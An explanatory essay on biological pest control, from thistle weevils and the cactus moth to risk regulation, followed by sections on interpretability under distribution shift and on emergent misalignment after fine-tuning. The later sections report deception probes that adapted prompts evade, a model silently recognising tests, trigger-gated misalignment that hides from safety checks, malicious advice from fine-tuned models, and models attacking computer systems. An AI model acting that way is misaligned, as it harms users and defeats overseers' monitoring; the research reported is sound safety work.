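The tests did not show how much damage the weevil would do. By 2001 it was using 22 of the native species. In 1993 it reached sand prairie in Nebraska, where ecologists were already studying Platte thistle, a sparse native plant. Earlier experiments had shown that native insects limited the thistle's seed production and numbers. By 1996 the weevil had cut seed production by a further 86 per cent, and the number of plants in the study plots then fell sharply. A native fly that feeds in the same flowerheads also declined.

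*Re-test of Rhinocyllus conicus host specificity, and the prediction of ecological risk* (Arnett and Louda, 2002) tested whether the weevil had evolved a taste for native thistles after its release. It repeated the main tests on weevils whose ancestors had lived in North America for about 28 generations. Each of 32 cages held two mating pairs, a branch of musk thistle and a branch of Platte thistle. The weevils laid eggs on the musk thistle in 93 per cent of the cages and on the Platte thistle in 68 per cent, and laid significantly more eggs on musk thistle. Which thistle the weevils had come from made no difference. Larvae also grew larger on musk thistle.

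Larvae whose parents came from musk thistle grew less well on Platte thistle than larvae whose parents came from Platte thistle. This difference could be the start of adaptation to the new host, or just an effect of what the mothers had eaten. But the weevils still preferred musk thistle, so a change in preference does not explain the damage.

Arnett and Louda's simpler explanation is that musk thistle, which the weevil prefers, does not grow alongside Platte thistle in the Nebraska Sand Hills, so weevils that reached the area ate Platte thistle instead. Suppose a weevil lays 80 of its 100 eggs on musk thistle and 20 on Platte thistle when both are within reach. Where there is no musk thistle, it may lay all 100 on Platte thistle, five times as many, without any change in its preference. The same could happen wherever the weevil succeeds in making musk thistle scarce.

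The weevils' preference for musk thistle may not protect every native thistle, even where musk thistle is common. In laboratory tests reported in *Evaluation of ecological risk to populations of a threatened plant* (2005), weevils showed no significant preference between musk thistle and Pitcher's thistle, a native species that the United States lists as threatened. Nobody had tested the weevils on Pitcher's thistle before releasing them.

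Much of the risk was known and judged acceptable. In *Rhinocyllus conicus*, Gassmann and Louda (2001) reviewed data from before and after the weevil's release and called the attack on native thistles "predictable, if not predicted". They found that the data had justified further tests of the likely damage, but nobody did them. Entomologists had instead reasoned that damage would be slight because the weevil preferred musk thistle, did less well on *Cirsium*, and could not build up its numbers on thinly scattered native thistles. Each statement was reasonable, but the conclusion rested on a chain of verbal reasoning, as the case for the cane toad had.

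Few people minded if the chain was wrong. The Integrated Weed Control Project, which supplies control agents in the United States, explains that regulators approved the weevil because native thistles "were not valued at the time". Some ranchers saw damage to them as a bonus. Hoddle concludes that the problem was changing values and poor rules on moving insects, not a flaw in host-range testing.

A second weevil, *Larinus planus*, counts against that conclusion. Entomologists rejected it in the 1960s because it ate even more kinds of thistle, but it later reached the eastern United States by accident. A researcher tested it on five native *Cirsium* species before Canada released it against Canada thistle, which is a European weed despite its name. In the larger trials, the weevils laid eggs on two of the native species, but no new adults emerged. The researcher concluded in 1990 that the weevil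 was unlikely to form significant populations on native thistles, and government agencies spread it through six western states and British Columbia.

In Colorado, *Larinus* later destroyed 75 per cent of the main seed-producing flowerheads of Tracy's thistle, an uncommon native plant, while Canada thistle growing nearby lost only about 5 per cent of its seed to all insects combined. Tracy's thistle is a variety of wavyleaf thistle, one of the five species tested. The testers had cared about native thistles and included the right species, but they still misjudged the damage.

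In Lotka-Volterra terms, a host-range test shows which of an agent's effects on other species could be nonzero. It does not show how large those effects will be in the field or how abundant the agent will become.

### The prickly-pear moth

*Cactoblastis cactorum*, the moth that brought prickly pear under control in Australia, shows another reason why a correct host range is not enough. Field studies in South America had established that its larvae develop on almost every kind of prickly pear and on hardly anything else. Australia has no native cacti, so the moth had no close relatives of its target to attack after its release there in 1926.

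In 1957 people released the same moth on the Caribbean island of Nevis, this time against native prickly pears that had become weeds. The cacti declined within three years. The moth spread through the Caribbean and turned up in Florida in 1989, having either flown there or come on nursery plants from the Dominican Republic. It now develops on five of Florida's six native prickly pears and hinders attempts to restore one that is close to extinction. In one study it damaged up to 90 per cent of the plants of *Opuntia stricta*, a common species whose control by the moth in Australia is considered a success. Fifteen per cent of the monitored plants died.

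*Opuntia stricta* grows all around the Gulf of Mexico, so the moth could spread along it to Mexico, where people farm prickly pears and many species grow wild. In the 1960s, American officials considered releasing the moth in the continental United States but decided against it, partly because it might harm Mexico's farms. They were right about what the moth would eat, but their decision did not apply to an island where another government had already released it.

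Hoddle argues that the moth should not count as a biological control agent in North America, since nobody released it there. Hinz and colleagues think people should have anticipated its spread to the United States and never taken it to the Caribbean. Their view is more useful to planners, because insects spread across borders. Like the moth, the tamarisk beetle kept to its expected hosts but caused trouble by spreading farther than planners had predicted.

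### The critics and the new rules

Francis Howarth, an entomologist in Hawaii, argued in 1983 and 1991 that biological control had harmed native species and that people were wrong to treat it as a safe alternative to pesticides. Daniel Simberloff and Peter Stiling added in 1996 that the shortage of known harm was poor evidence of safety because so few people had looked for it. Hoddle, who defends biological control, accepts that a lack of evidence does not show that agents are harmless. Critics also objected that nobody can recall an agent once it has spread, that agents leave farmland for natural habitats, and that they may evolve to use new hosts.

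Heimpel and Cock (2017), in *Shifting paradigms in the history of classical biological control*, count at least ten introductions that caused unintended harm. They conclude that these cases led to a concern with risk that dominated the field by the 1990s.

Hinz and colleagues divide the history of testing into three periods. Until 1960, researchers either did no tests or mainly checked that an agent would not eat crops. From 1961 to 1990, they tested more of the weed's close relatives, but usually chose species from the weed's native range, not the species at risk in the country of release. From about 1990, they increasingly tested plants native to the country of release, and DNA studies gave them better family trees for choosing which plants to test.

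New laws encouraged the last change. Australia passed a Biological Control Act in 1984, and South Africa passed an Environment Conservation Act in 1989. A 1996 act in New Zealand requires a national regulator to weigh a new organism's benefits against its risks before anyone may release it. The United States had passed its National Environmental Policy Act much earlier, but applied it to control agents only in the 1990s.

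American applicants now send their test results and an environmental assessment to APHIS, the animal and plant health service of the US Department of Agriculture. APHIS consults government and academic scientists, other agencies, Native American communities and the public. An advisory group with members from the United States, Canada and Mexico considers whether a weed-control agent might cross a border, the question the Nevis release raised. According to the website iBiocontrol, regulators reject any agent that attacks crops or protected species. In August 2000, after people had been spreading *Rhinocyllus* in the United States for 31 years, APHIS removed it from the list of insects that could be moved between states without further approval.

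In the 1990s, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization issued a voluntary code of conduct, which became a standard under the International Plant Protection Convention. Sheppard and colleagues say that governments that have signed the convention must respect its requirement for a risk assessment. They recommend that the assessment cover indirect effects as well as direct attack, and that it consider threatened species, human health, soil and water. They also warn that the guidelines have significant gaps for agents released into natural habitats, because the convention's standards are mainly about protecting plants from pests.

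### How often agents attack other species

Hinz and colleagues compiled the most complete record for weed agents, covering those released by 2008. Of 457 agents, 60 (13.1 per cent) had attacked native plants, crops or other useful plants in the field, and 42 of those had attacked native plants.

Many of the attacks were minor. The researchers divided them into 132 cases and sorted most of these into three kinds:

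- In 14 per cent, swarming insects briefly fed on unrelated plants after eating most of the weed.
- In 44 per cent, the agent spilled over onto related plants near the weed but could not persist on them without it.
- In 33 per cent, the agent could sustain itself on the other plant indefinitely.

A weevil released in Canada in 1997 against houndstongue is a well-studied example of spillover. Researchers followed a native relative of the weed for three years at sites with and without houndstongue. The weevil attacked the native plant but did not persist in attacking it where houndstongue was absent, and population models showed that only the weed would decline as a result. Hinz and colleagues judge only two of the 457 agents, *Rhinocyllus* and *Larinus planus*, likely to reduce whole populations of non-target plants through sustained attack. They treat the prickly-pear moth in Florida as a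 separate case because nobody intended it to go there.

The record has improved over time. Among agents first released before 1961, 18.2 per cent attacked non-target plants, compared with 9.9 per cent of those from 1991 to 2008, though the drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061). The share of agents that made sustained attacks fell more steeply, from 12 per cent to 1 per cent. A later review by Hinz and others, cited by Undark, found that about 5 per cent of agents released from 2009 to 2016 attacked non-target plants at all.

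Recent agents may look safer partly because people have had fewer years to notice their attacks. *Rhinocyllus* had been in North America for about 25 years before it reached the Nebraska prairie where ecologists measured its effects. The 5 per cent figure will therefore probably rise, although better testing probably caused at least some of the decline.

Hinz and colleagues judged that 70 of the 132 cases (53 per cent) were foreseeable from information available before the release. In 21 of those 70, mostly involving thistle weevils, the damage was greater than expected, so only 49 cases (37 per cent) were foreseeable in both kind and extent. In 58 of the 62 cases that were not foreseeable, nobody had tested the plant that was attacked. In the other four, tests had wrongly indicated that the agent would not attack the plant, but none of those attacks did significant harm.

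So agents have rarely been seen attacking plants that tests had found safe. The researchers infer that a better choice of test plants would have prevented most of the surprises. This is plausible, since 76 per cent of all cases involved plants in the weed's own family, which Wapshere's method would test first. But the right plant is easier to pick in hindsight, especially in a family with hundreds of native species.

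### What the record leaves out

The figure of 13.1 per cent is probably too low. In New Zealand, eight (16 per cent) of the 50 weed agents released by 2008 are known to have attacked other plants. But researchers have systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50, and the share among those is 24 per cent. Hinz and colleagues think New Zealand has the most thorough surveys in the world, so records elsewhere may miss more of these attacks.

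The total of 457 also includes agents that died out and so had little chance to attack anything. EPPO reports that researchers could rate the effect on the target weed for only 313 of the 468 agents released by 2012. If those 313 are roughly the agents that became established, the 60 known attackers are about 19 per cent of them.

People often discover harm by accident. Takahashi and colleagues (2009) note that the evidence against both thistle weevils came from ecologists who happened to notice the damage, not from planned monitoring. Unusually, ecologists had years of data on Platte thistle from before the weevil arrived. A rare plant that nobody was studying could have declined just as much without anyone recording it.

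Hinz and colleagues left out indirect effects, such as those of the knapweed gall flies on mice, because few have been documented for agents used against weeds. A test that puts one insect on one plant cannot detect such effects. Like Pearson and Callaway, who studied those mice, Hinz and colleagues want regulators to consider how well an agent is likely to work.

There is less evidence about agents that attack insects. Louda and colleagues cite a survey of Hawaii in which 7 per cent of 59 introduced predators and 10 per cent of 115 parasitoids (insects whose larvae grow in or on other insects and kill them) attacked native species that were not their targets. Host-range testing began later for these agents than for weed agents, and its results are harder to interpret. Hoddle says researchers have not yet found traits that reliably predict which native insects a parasitoid will harm.

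### How often agents work

The benefits are as hard to count as the harm. People have released insects against insect pests more than 5,000 times since 1888. Louda and colleagues report that a third to a half of these releases established a population, 3 per cent fully controlled the pest and another 11 per cent partially controlled it. Heimpel and Cock count at least 226 insect pests and 57 weeds that insects have partially or completely controlled somewhere in the world. The two results are compatible because people often release several agents against one pest, or the same agent in several countries.

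Weed agents seem to do better. Of the 313 that researchers could rate, 55 per cent caused medium, variable or heavy damage to the weed. But an agent can damage individual plants without reducing their numbers, as the gall flies did on knapweed. Kayri Havens of the Chicago Botanic Garden and colleagues reviewed more than 425 studies of weed agents. The garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* reports that fewer than 3 per cent of the studies were designed well enough to detect a decline in the weed and also found a measurable effect of the insect. Most of the studies could not have shown whether the agent worked, so the rest cannot be counted as failures.

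### Are the rules now too cautious?

Releases of new agents have fallen sharply worldwide in recent decades. Undark reported in November 2025 that testing and permits for one agent in the United States take three to 15 years and cost $1 million to $2 million. George Heimpel told the magazine that many people think regulation has become a little too risk-averse. Mark Wright, an insect ecologist at the University of Hawaii, called the American procedure "a long, convoluted, crazy process".

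Abram, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Weighing consequences of action and inaction in invasive insect management* that regulators should consider the damage an invader will do if nobody acts, as well as the damage an agent might do. In 2005 a gall wasp reached Hawaii and began killing the wiliwili, a native tree of the islands' endangered dry forests. It killed so many that conservationists began storing seeds in case the tree died out. In 2008 researchers released another wasp that kills the gall wasp's larvae, and the tree survived. Wright thinks it might otherwise have become extinct. The harm to the wiliwili from a 15-year delay could have outweighed a moderate risk to native insects.

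*Successes We May Not Have Had*, which Hinz co-wrote in 2014, reviews agents that controlled weeds well in the United States but would probably not be approved today. It criticises rejecting an agent for any chance that it will feed on a valued plant, and proposes giving more weight to the plants an insect uses in the field, its realised host range, than to what it will eat in a cage. The South African eggplant beetles support that proposal. *Rhinocyllus* suggests it has a limit, because the weevil's realised host range in Europe could not show what it would do in a prairie without musk thistle.

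The low rate of harm in recent years is a weak argument for relaxing the rules, since strict rules may have produced it. The record also cannot show how many safe and useful agents regulators have rejected, because nobody released them. A stronger argument is that a single standard of safety applies regardless of how much is at stake. *A benefit–risk analysis for biological control introductions* (2024) proposes comparing a release's expected benefits and harms to native species, and counts a reduction in pesticide use among the benefits. Such a comparison would favour releasing an agent to protect a tree close to extinction, but would favour caution if the target were a weed that merely lowers the value of pasture. It would still need an estimate of how much damage an agent will do in the field, which host-range tests do not provide.

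Researchers also disagree about how far an insect's choice of host could evolve. Havens told Undark that an insect facing starvation may evolve a preference for a slightly different plant. Heimpel and Hinz accept that a specialist could shift gradually to a close relative of its host, but they think a jump to something entirely new is very unlikely, and Heimpel knows of no recorded case. The thistle weevils' case is consistent with both views, because they did their damage without evolving.

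Both sides want more monitoring after release. Heimpel says it is easier to get money for a pest that is still causing trouble than for one already under control, and Havens adds that budget cuts in the United States are making money even harder to find. New Zealand funds years of surveys. Quentin Paynter, who works on weed control there, says the surveys have found no major harm to crops or native species but have revealed mistakes in earlier tests that researchers can now avoid. *Successes We May Not Have Had* recommends requiring such surveys in every American release permit.

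## Simplified explanations of neural networks on unfamiliar inputs

In cages, thistle weevils preferred musk thistle, but on a prairie without musk thistle they badly damaged a native plant. Researchers risk a similar mistake when they check an explanation of a neural network on one set of inputs and then rely on it for others.

People accept simplified explanations of neural networks, like coarse models of ecosystems, because they fit the conditions observed so far. Networks are much easier to study than ecosystems, and researchers can read every weight exactly, so measurement error cannot explain a failure. But an explanation can still fail because researchers left something out or checked it on too narrow a set of inputs.

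Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, draw a parallel with neuroscience, where researchers used to study the retina with simple bars and grids and so missed neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, draw one with genetics, where a correlation can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without showing the mechanism. The comparison with ecological interventions is also an analogy, so it can suggest what to look for in a network, but only experiments on networks can show whether it is there.

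Researchers can run a network on any input they can write down and see what it does. They need an explanation mainly for inputs that nobody has thought to try, and nobody has checked the explanation on those inputs either.

### Brackets and computer code

Friedman and colleagues first posted their experiments in 2023. They studied small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A Transformer reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, such as words or single characters, and its *attention heads* carry information from one position to another. At each position a head computes a list of numbers called a query, q, and for each position j it can draw on, another list called a key, k_j. The share of attention that goes to position j is

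exp(q·k_j) / Σ_m exp(q·k_m)

so the head takes most of its information from positions whose keys match the query well.

The networks learned to complete strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. After training on 200,000 strings, the networks were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, and nearly perfect on strings whose pattern had not. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, they were right about 75 per cent of the time.

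Friedman and colleagues then simplified one attention head in three ways:

- *Dimensionality reduction* kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most across 1,000 training strings.
- *Clustering* replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small set of typical ones.
- *One-hot attention* gave all the attention to the single best match.

The experiments measured *faithfulness*, the degree to which the simplified network reproduced the original's behaviour. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100 per cent of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always correct, but the simplified network often made different predictions. Simplifying the network by clustering produced a similar gap. Judging the original by these simplifications would therefore underestimate how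 well it handles new patterns.

One-hot attention led to the opposite error. It was faithful to the original network on familiar and new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the network on deeper nesting, so it would have made the network look better than it was.

Dimensionality reduction may fail for the same reason as a species list that includes only abundant species. It keeps what varies most, which may not be what matters most on an unfamiliar input. Suppose, for illustration, that one number in each key is +3 at odd depths and −3 at even depths, while another is +0.5 or −0.5 and separates depth 2 from depth 4. The first number accounts for about 97 per cent of the variance, so a one-dimensional simplification keeps only that number. The simplification works on strings with only one open bracket at an even depth but fails on strings with two. Friedman and colleagues found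 that their simplified keys captured coarse features such as odd and even depth but lost finer ones.

Researchers repeated the test on larger networks, which they trained to predict the next character in Java functions and then tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Networks with a simplified attention head agreed with the original less often on the unfamiliar languages than on Java, though there was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java. The gap was small for spaces and keywords, which a network can often predict from nearby characters, and largest for names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that helped to copy such names cut agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on an unfamiliar language.

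A check on Java alone would have shown that this head's simplification was poor. The four-dimensional version of the bracket network is more worrying because it passed the test on familiar inputs almost perfectly. The networks were small, however, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Explanations of larger networks usually simplify many components at once, which could widen the gaps.

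### Predicting which rule a network will follow

Li and colleagues asked whether researchers could use a network's internal activity on familiar inputs to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of one type of bracket. The strings to accept had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, correctly nested, and the strings to reject had unequal numbers. A network could therefore succeed by counting brackets or by checking their nesting, and researchers could not tell which it did from its training results. Similarly, ecological models that predict different effects from an intervention can fit the same population counts.

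All 270 networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". Sixty-six networks accepted every one, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90 per cent. Another 18 judged these strings by their first symbol alone. They could not have been using this shortcut on familiar strings, because it would have caused many mistakes.

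Li and colleagues predicted which rule a network would follow by examining its attention heads as it finished reading a familiar string. Some heads distinguished positions that broke the nesting rule, where more brackets had closed than opened, from the rest. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. The method missed about a third of the networks that followed the rule.

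They also measured how well the heads ranked networks set aside for testing. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule ranks above one that does not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The heads scored 0.85, while the training settings alone, such as the number of layers, scored 0.95. Knowing how networks with similar settings had turned out was more useful than examining the heads, just as a record of past invasions can help predict new ones without a known mechanism. But for combinations of settings that had not been seen before, the settings scored only 0.54 and the heads scored 0.73.

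A pattern in a network can predict that the network will follow a rule without helping it do so. The researchers tested this by *ablation*, which disables part of a network. They made every head spread its attention evenly, then retested the networks. Networks with heads that consistently picked out the rule-breaking positions became worse at following the nesting rule, but networks with a second type, called *sign-matching heads*, became better at it. Networks with sign-matching heads tended to follow the nesting rule, even though the heads made them worse at it.

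This reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. But someone making a forecast would have to classify them by their behaviour on familiar strings, and when the researchers did that, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings picked out rule-breaking positions on unfamiliar ones instead.

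A second experiment gives a simpler example of a feature that predicts behavior without causing it. Li and colleagues studied 79 networks that turned English statements into questions. A network could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These were always the same word in training, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Networks with an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary were more likely to correctly move that word, but ablating those heads made almost no difference.

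The prediction was only modestly successful. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76 per cent followed the main-clause rule, and those that did made up 85 per cent of all the networks that followed it. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks followed the rule. Predicting from the presence of a head was therefore right for about 72 per cent of the networks, compared with 67 per cent for assuming that every network followed the rule.

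An ablation's effect on familiar inputs may also poorly predict its effect on unfamiliar ones. In the bracket networks, evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6 per cent but had large effects on unfamiliar strings, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup mechanisms that work only on familiar inputs. Similarly, ecologists who removed starfish from a sheltered shore could have underestimated the effect of starfish on an exposed headland.

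Li and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations partly by how well they predict behaviour on unseen inputs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also put prediction at the centre of a science of AI, and one of their examples comes from natural history. In 1862 Charles Darwin saw an orchid whose nectar lay at the end of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. People found the moth more than 40 years later.

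### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Some tools describe only one aspect of a network. One is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Probes need little extra computation because the network has already computed the activations.

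*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) tested linear probes for deception. Using a single probe for every kind of deception raised the AUC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108, but the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results, so this gain is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that a monitor could achieve the larger gain if its designers knew in advance what kind of deception to expect.

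Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that probes trained on short inputs to recognise misuse did poorly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text dilutes a short harmful passage. Designs that use the highest-scoring passage handled long inputs better, but probes also needed varied training data to work well on other kinds of unfamiliar input. The best probes performed about as well as a large language model doing the same job, at a tiny fraction of the cost, and the findings informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The probes tested still did little to stop people who adapted their prompts to evade detection.

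A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept, and that probes built from these features will depend less on accidental patterns in the training data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on 113 classification tasks, using the activations of two language models. For eight tasks they also changed the test data, for instance by altering the language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Probes built from features often did worse on the changed data than ordinary linear probes. They were also slightly worse on average on the unchanged data, so the change was not the only cause.

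One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The probe's eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on changed data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for a test of logical entailment. Some of the failures therefore came from accidental associations in the training data, although a third task seemed to need all eight features.

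The feature dictionary is not unique either. Biderman and colleagues note that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features, so two researchers could describe the same network in different terms.

Sparse autoencoder features have sometimes worked well on unfamiliar inputs. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that features from image networks classified unfamiliar images better than the original activations did. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested features that indicate whether a question can be answered. Their performance varied greatly across unfamiliar datasets, but a few matched a linear probe, and some worked where the probe failed. Choosing features by their performance on familiar data, as is usual, could miss those that work on unfamiliar data.

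*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines why tools fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. The problem arises when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Suppose it represents three concepts with two numbers, x and y, so that concept A adds (1, 0), B adds (0, 1) and C adds (−1, −1). The training data contain A with B, which gives (1, 1), and B with C, which gives (−1, 0). A linear probe for A places its boundary midway between these points and correctly classifies both by marking A as present when 2x + y is above 0.5. But A with C gives (0, −1), where 2x + y is −1, so the probe wrongly classifies A as absent.

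In this example, another linear probe, which answers yes when x is above −0.5, would get all three right, but nothing in the training data favours it. The paper shows that with more concepts than dimensions, there may be no linear probe that works for every combination. An alternative is *sparse coding*, which searches separately for the few concepts that best account for each input. If each amount must be zero or positive and at most two concepts can be present, only A and C can combine to make (0, −1). In the paper's tests, sparse coding recovered the concepts where sparse autoencoders, which use a fixed calculation instead of a new search for each input, did not.

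### Where the field stands in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

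Anthropic made this change partly because people may soon learn less from reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs to investigate why its models have behaved badly, including their attacks on real computer systems. Monitoring and investigation both make distribution shift a more pressing problem, because a monitor has to work on whatever users type and an investigation usually concerns an input nobody planned for.

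The team has had more success translating activations into text than explaining complete mechanisms. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so, and other methods supported this. But the training rewards a description only for how well the activation can be reconstructed from it, so the description may be false. Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

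Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding networks directly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most individual neurons are understandable and that the evidence for tangled concepts was misread. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, support this with short descriptions that predict when neurons will be active. The forum user testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, cites another of their findings, that removing the weakest 92 per cent of certain neuron activations raised the network's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent. The user then turns to the prompts on which such claims rest. An average can hide a large failure on rare inputs. If the whole increase fell on 1 per cent of the text, and the loss there had been typical before, it would almost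 quadruple.

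## Explanations of a network after fine-tuning

An explanation of a network describes only one set of weights, so even if it holds on every input, fine-tuning can make it out of date, just as evolution did with forecasts about Australia's rabbits. Developers have more control over fine-tuning than anyone had over the rabbits' evolution, because they choose the training data. They can also save a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*, at any step and examine it.

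### Insecure code and a broad change in behaviour

Early in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When given a message from someone who had had enough of their husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers named this *emergent misalignment*.

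The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a small set of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger one, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The original model almost never did. The lower figure is fairer, because Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers picked the small set afterwards for its interesting answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave misaligned answers less often, and GPT-4o mini did so only when the researchers asked for code.

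Two control datasets helped to narrow down the cause. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that models trained on the same requests with secure answers showed no misalignment. Neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment. The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. Those models were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a safety check without it would have missed the problem.

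Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. This is good evidence that few people expected them, although the researchers were rating surprise rather than making forecasts.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general the effect is by training 12 open models on insecure code and comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two were more misaligned than their copies in both of two training runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Three others were more misaligned in one run. Smaller models can also become misaligned, however. When Edward Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical, financial or sports advice instead, one with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time.

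The misalignment also appeared late. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant misalignment at step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93 per cent of the coding task. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided any detectable misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned.

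### A compact account, found afterwards

Researchers at OpenAI looked for what had changed inside the models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe the model's activations in terms of 2.1 million features.
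2. They ran both versions on 44 questions and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They *steered* the models, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. They kept the ten features that most strongly caused misalignment in the original model and reduced it in the fine-tuned ones.
4. They read the texts that activated those ten features most.

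The most powerful feature responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm. They suggest that a model learns to reproduce many kinds of character from its original training text. Training on bad advice would then strengthen a malicious character, because doing so makes bad advice more likely, and the model would also take on the rest of that character's behaviour.

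This account does not cover everything the fine-tuned models did. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but did not increase factual errors, though steering with other features could. The researchers acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for and had questions that brought it out.

The feature was still useful as a warning. When 5 per cent of the training data was bad, the feature's activity rose substantially, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only with larger shares of bad data. A checkpoint that passes a behavioural test, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's early stopping, may therefore have begun to change internally.

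### Has the account predicted anything new?

The persona account has passed some tests on cases that were not used to develop it. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found features that controlled misalignment in a small Llama model trained on bad financial advice. They then trained the model in six subjects while penalising any strengthening of those features. Misalignment fell by 93 per cent on average, while performance on the intended task fell by about 4 per cent.

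*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4 per cent. Both studies predicted how an intervention would alter a known effect. Predicting which training data will cause the effect is harder.

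The account has done less well on that question. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on human-written documents that activate such features did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that some models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned, which fits poorly with a single consistent character.

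Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, propose a different explanation. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured the distance between the original model's activations and its average activations on the training prompts. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness. They also challenge the idea of a general misalignment direction. Removing the misalignment direction found in a medical-advice model cut that model's misalignment from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 per cent.

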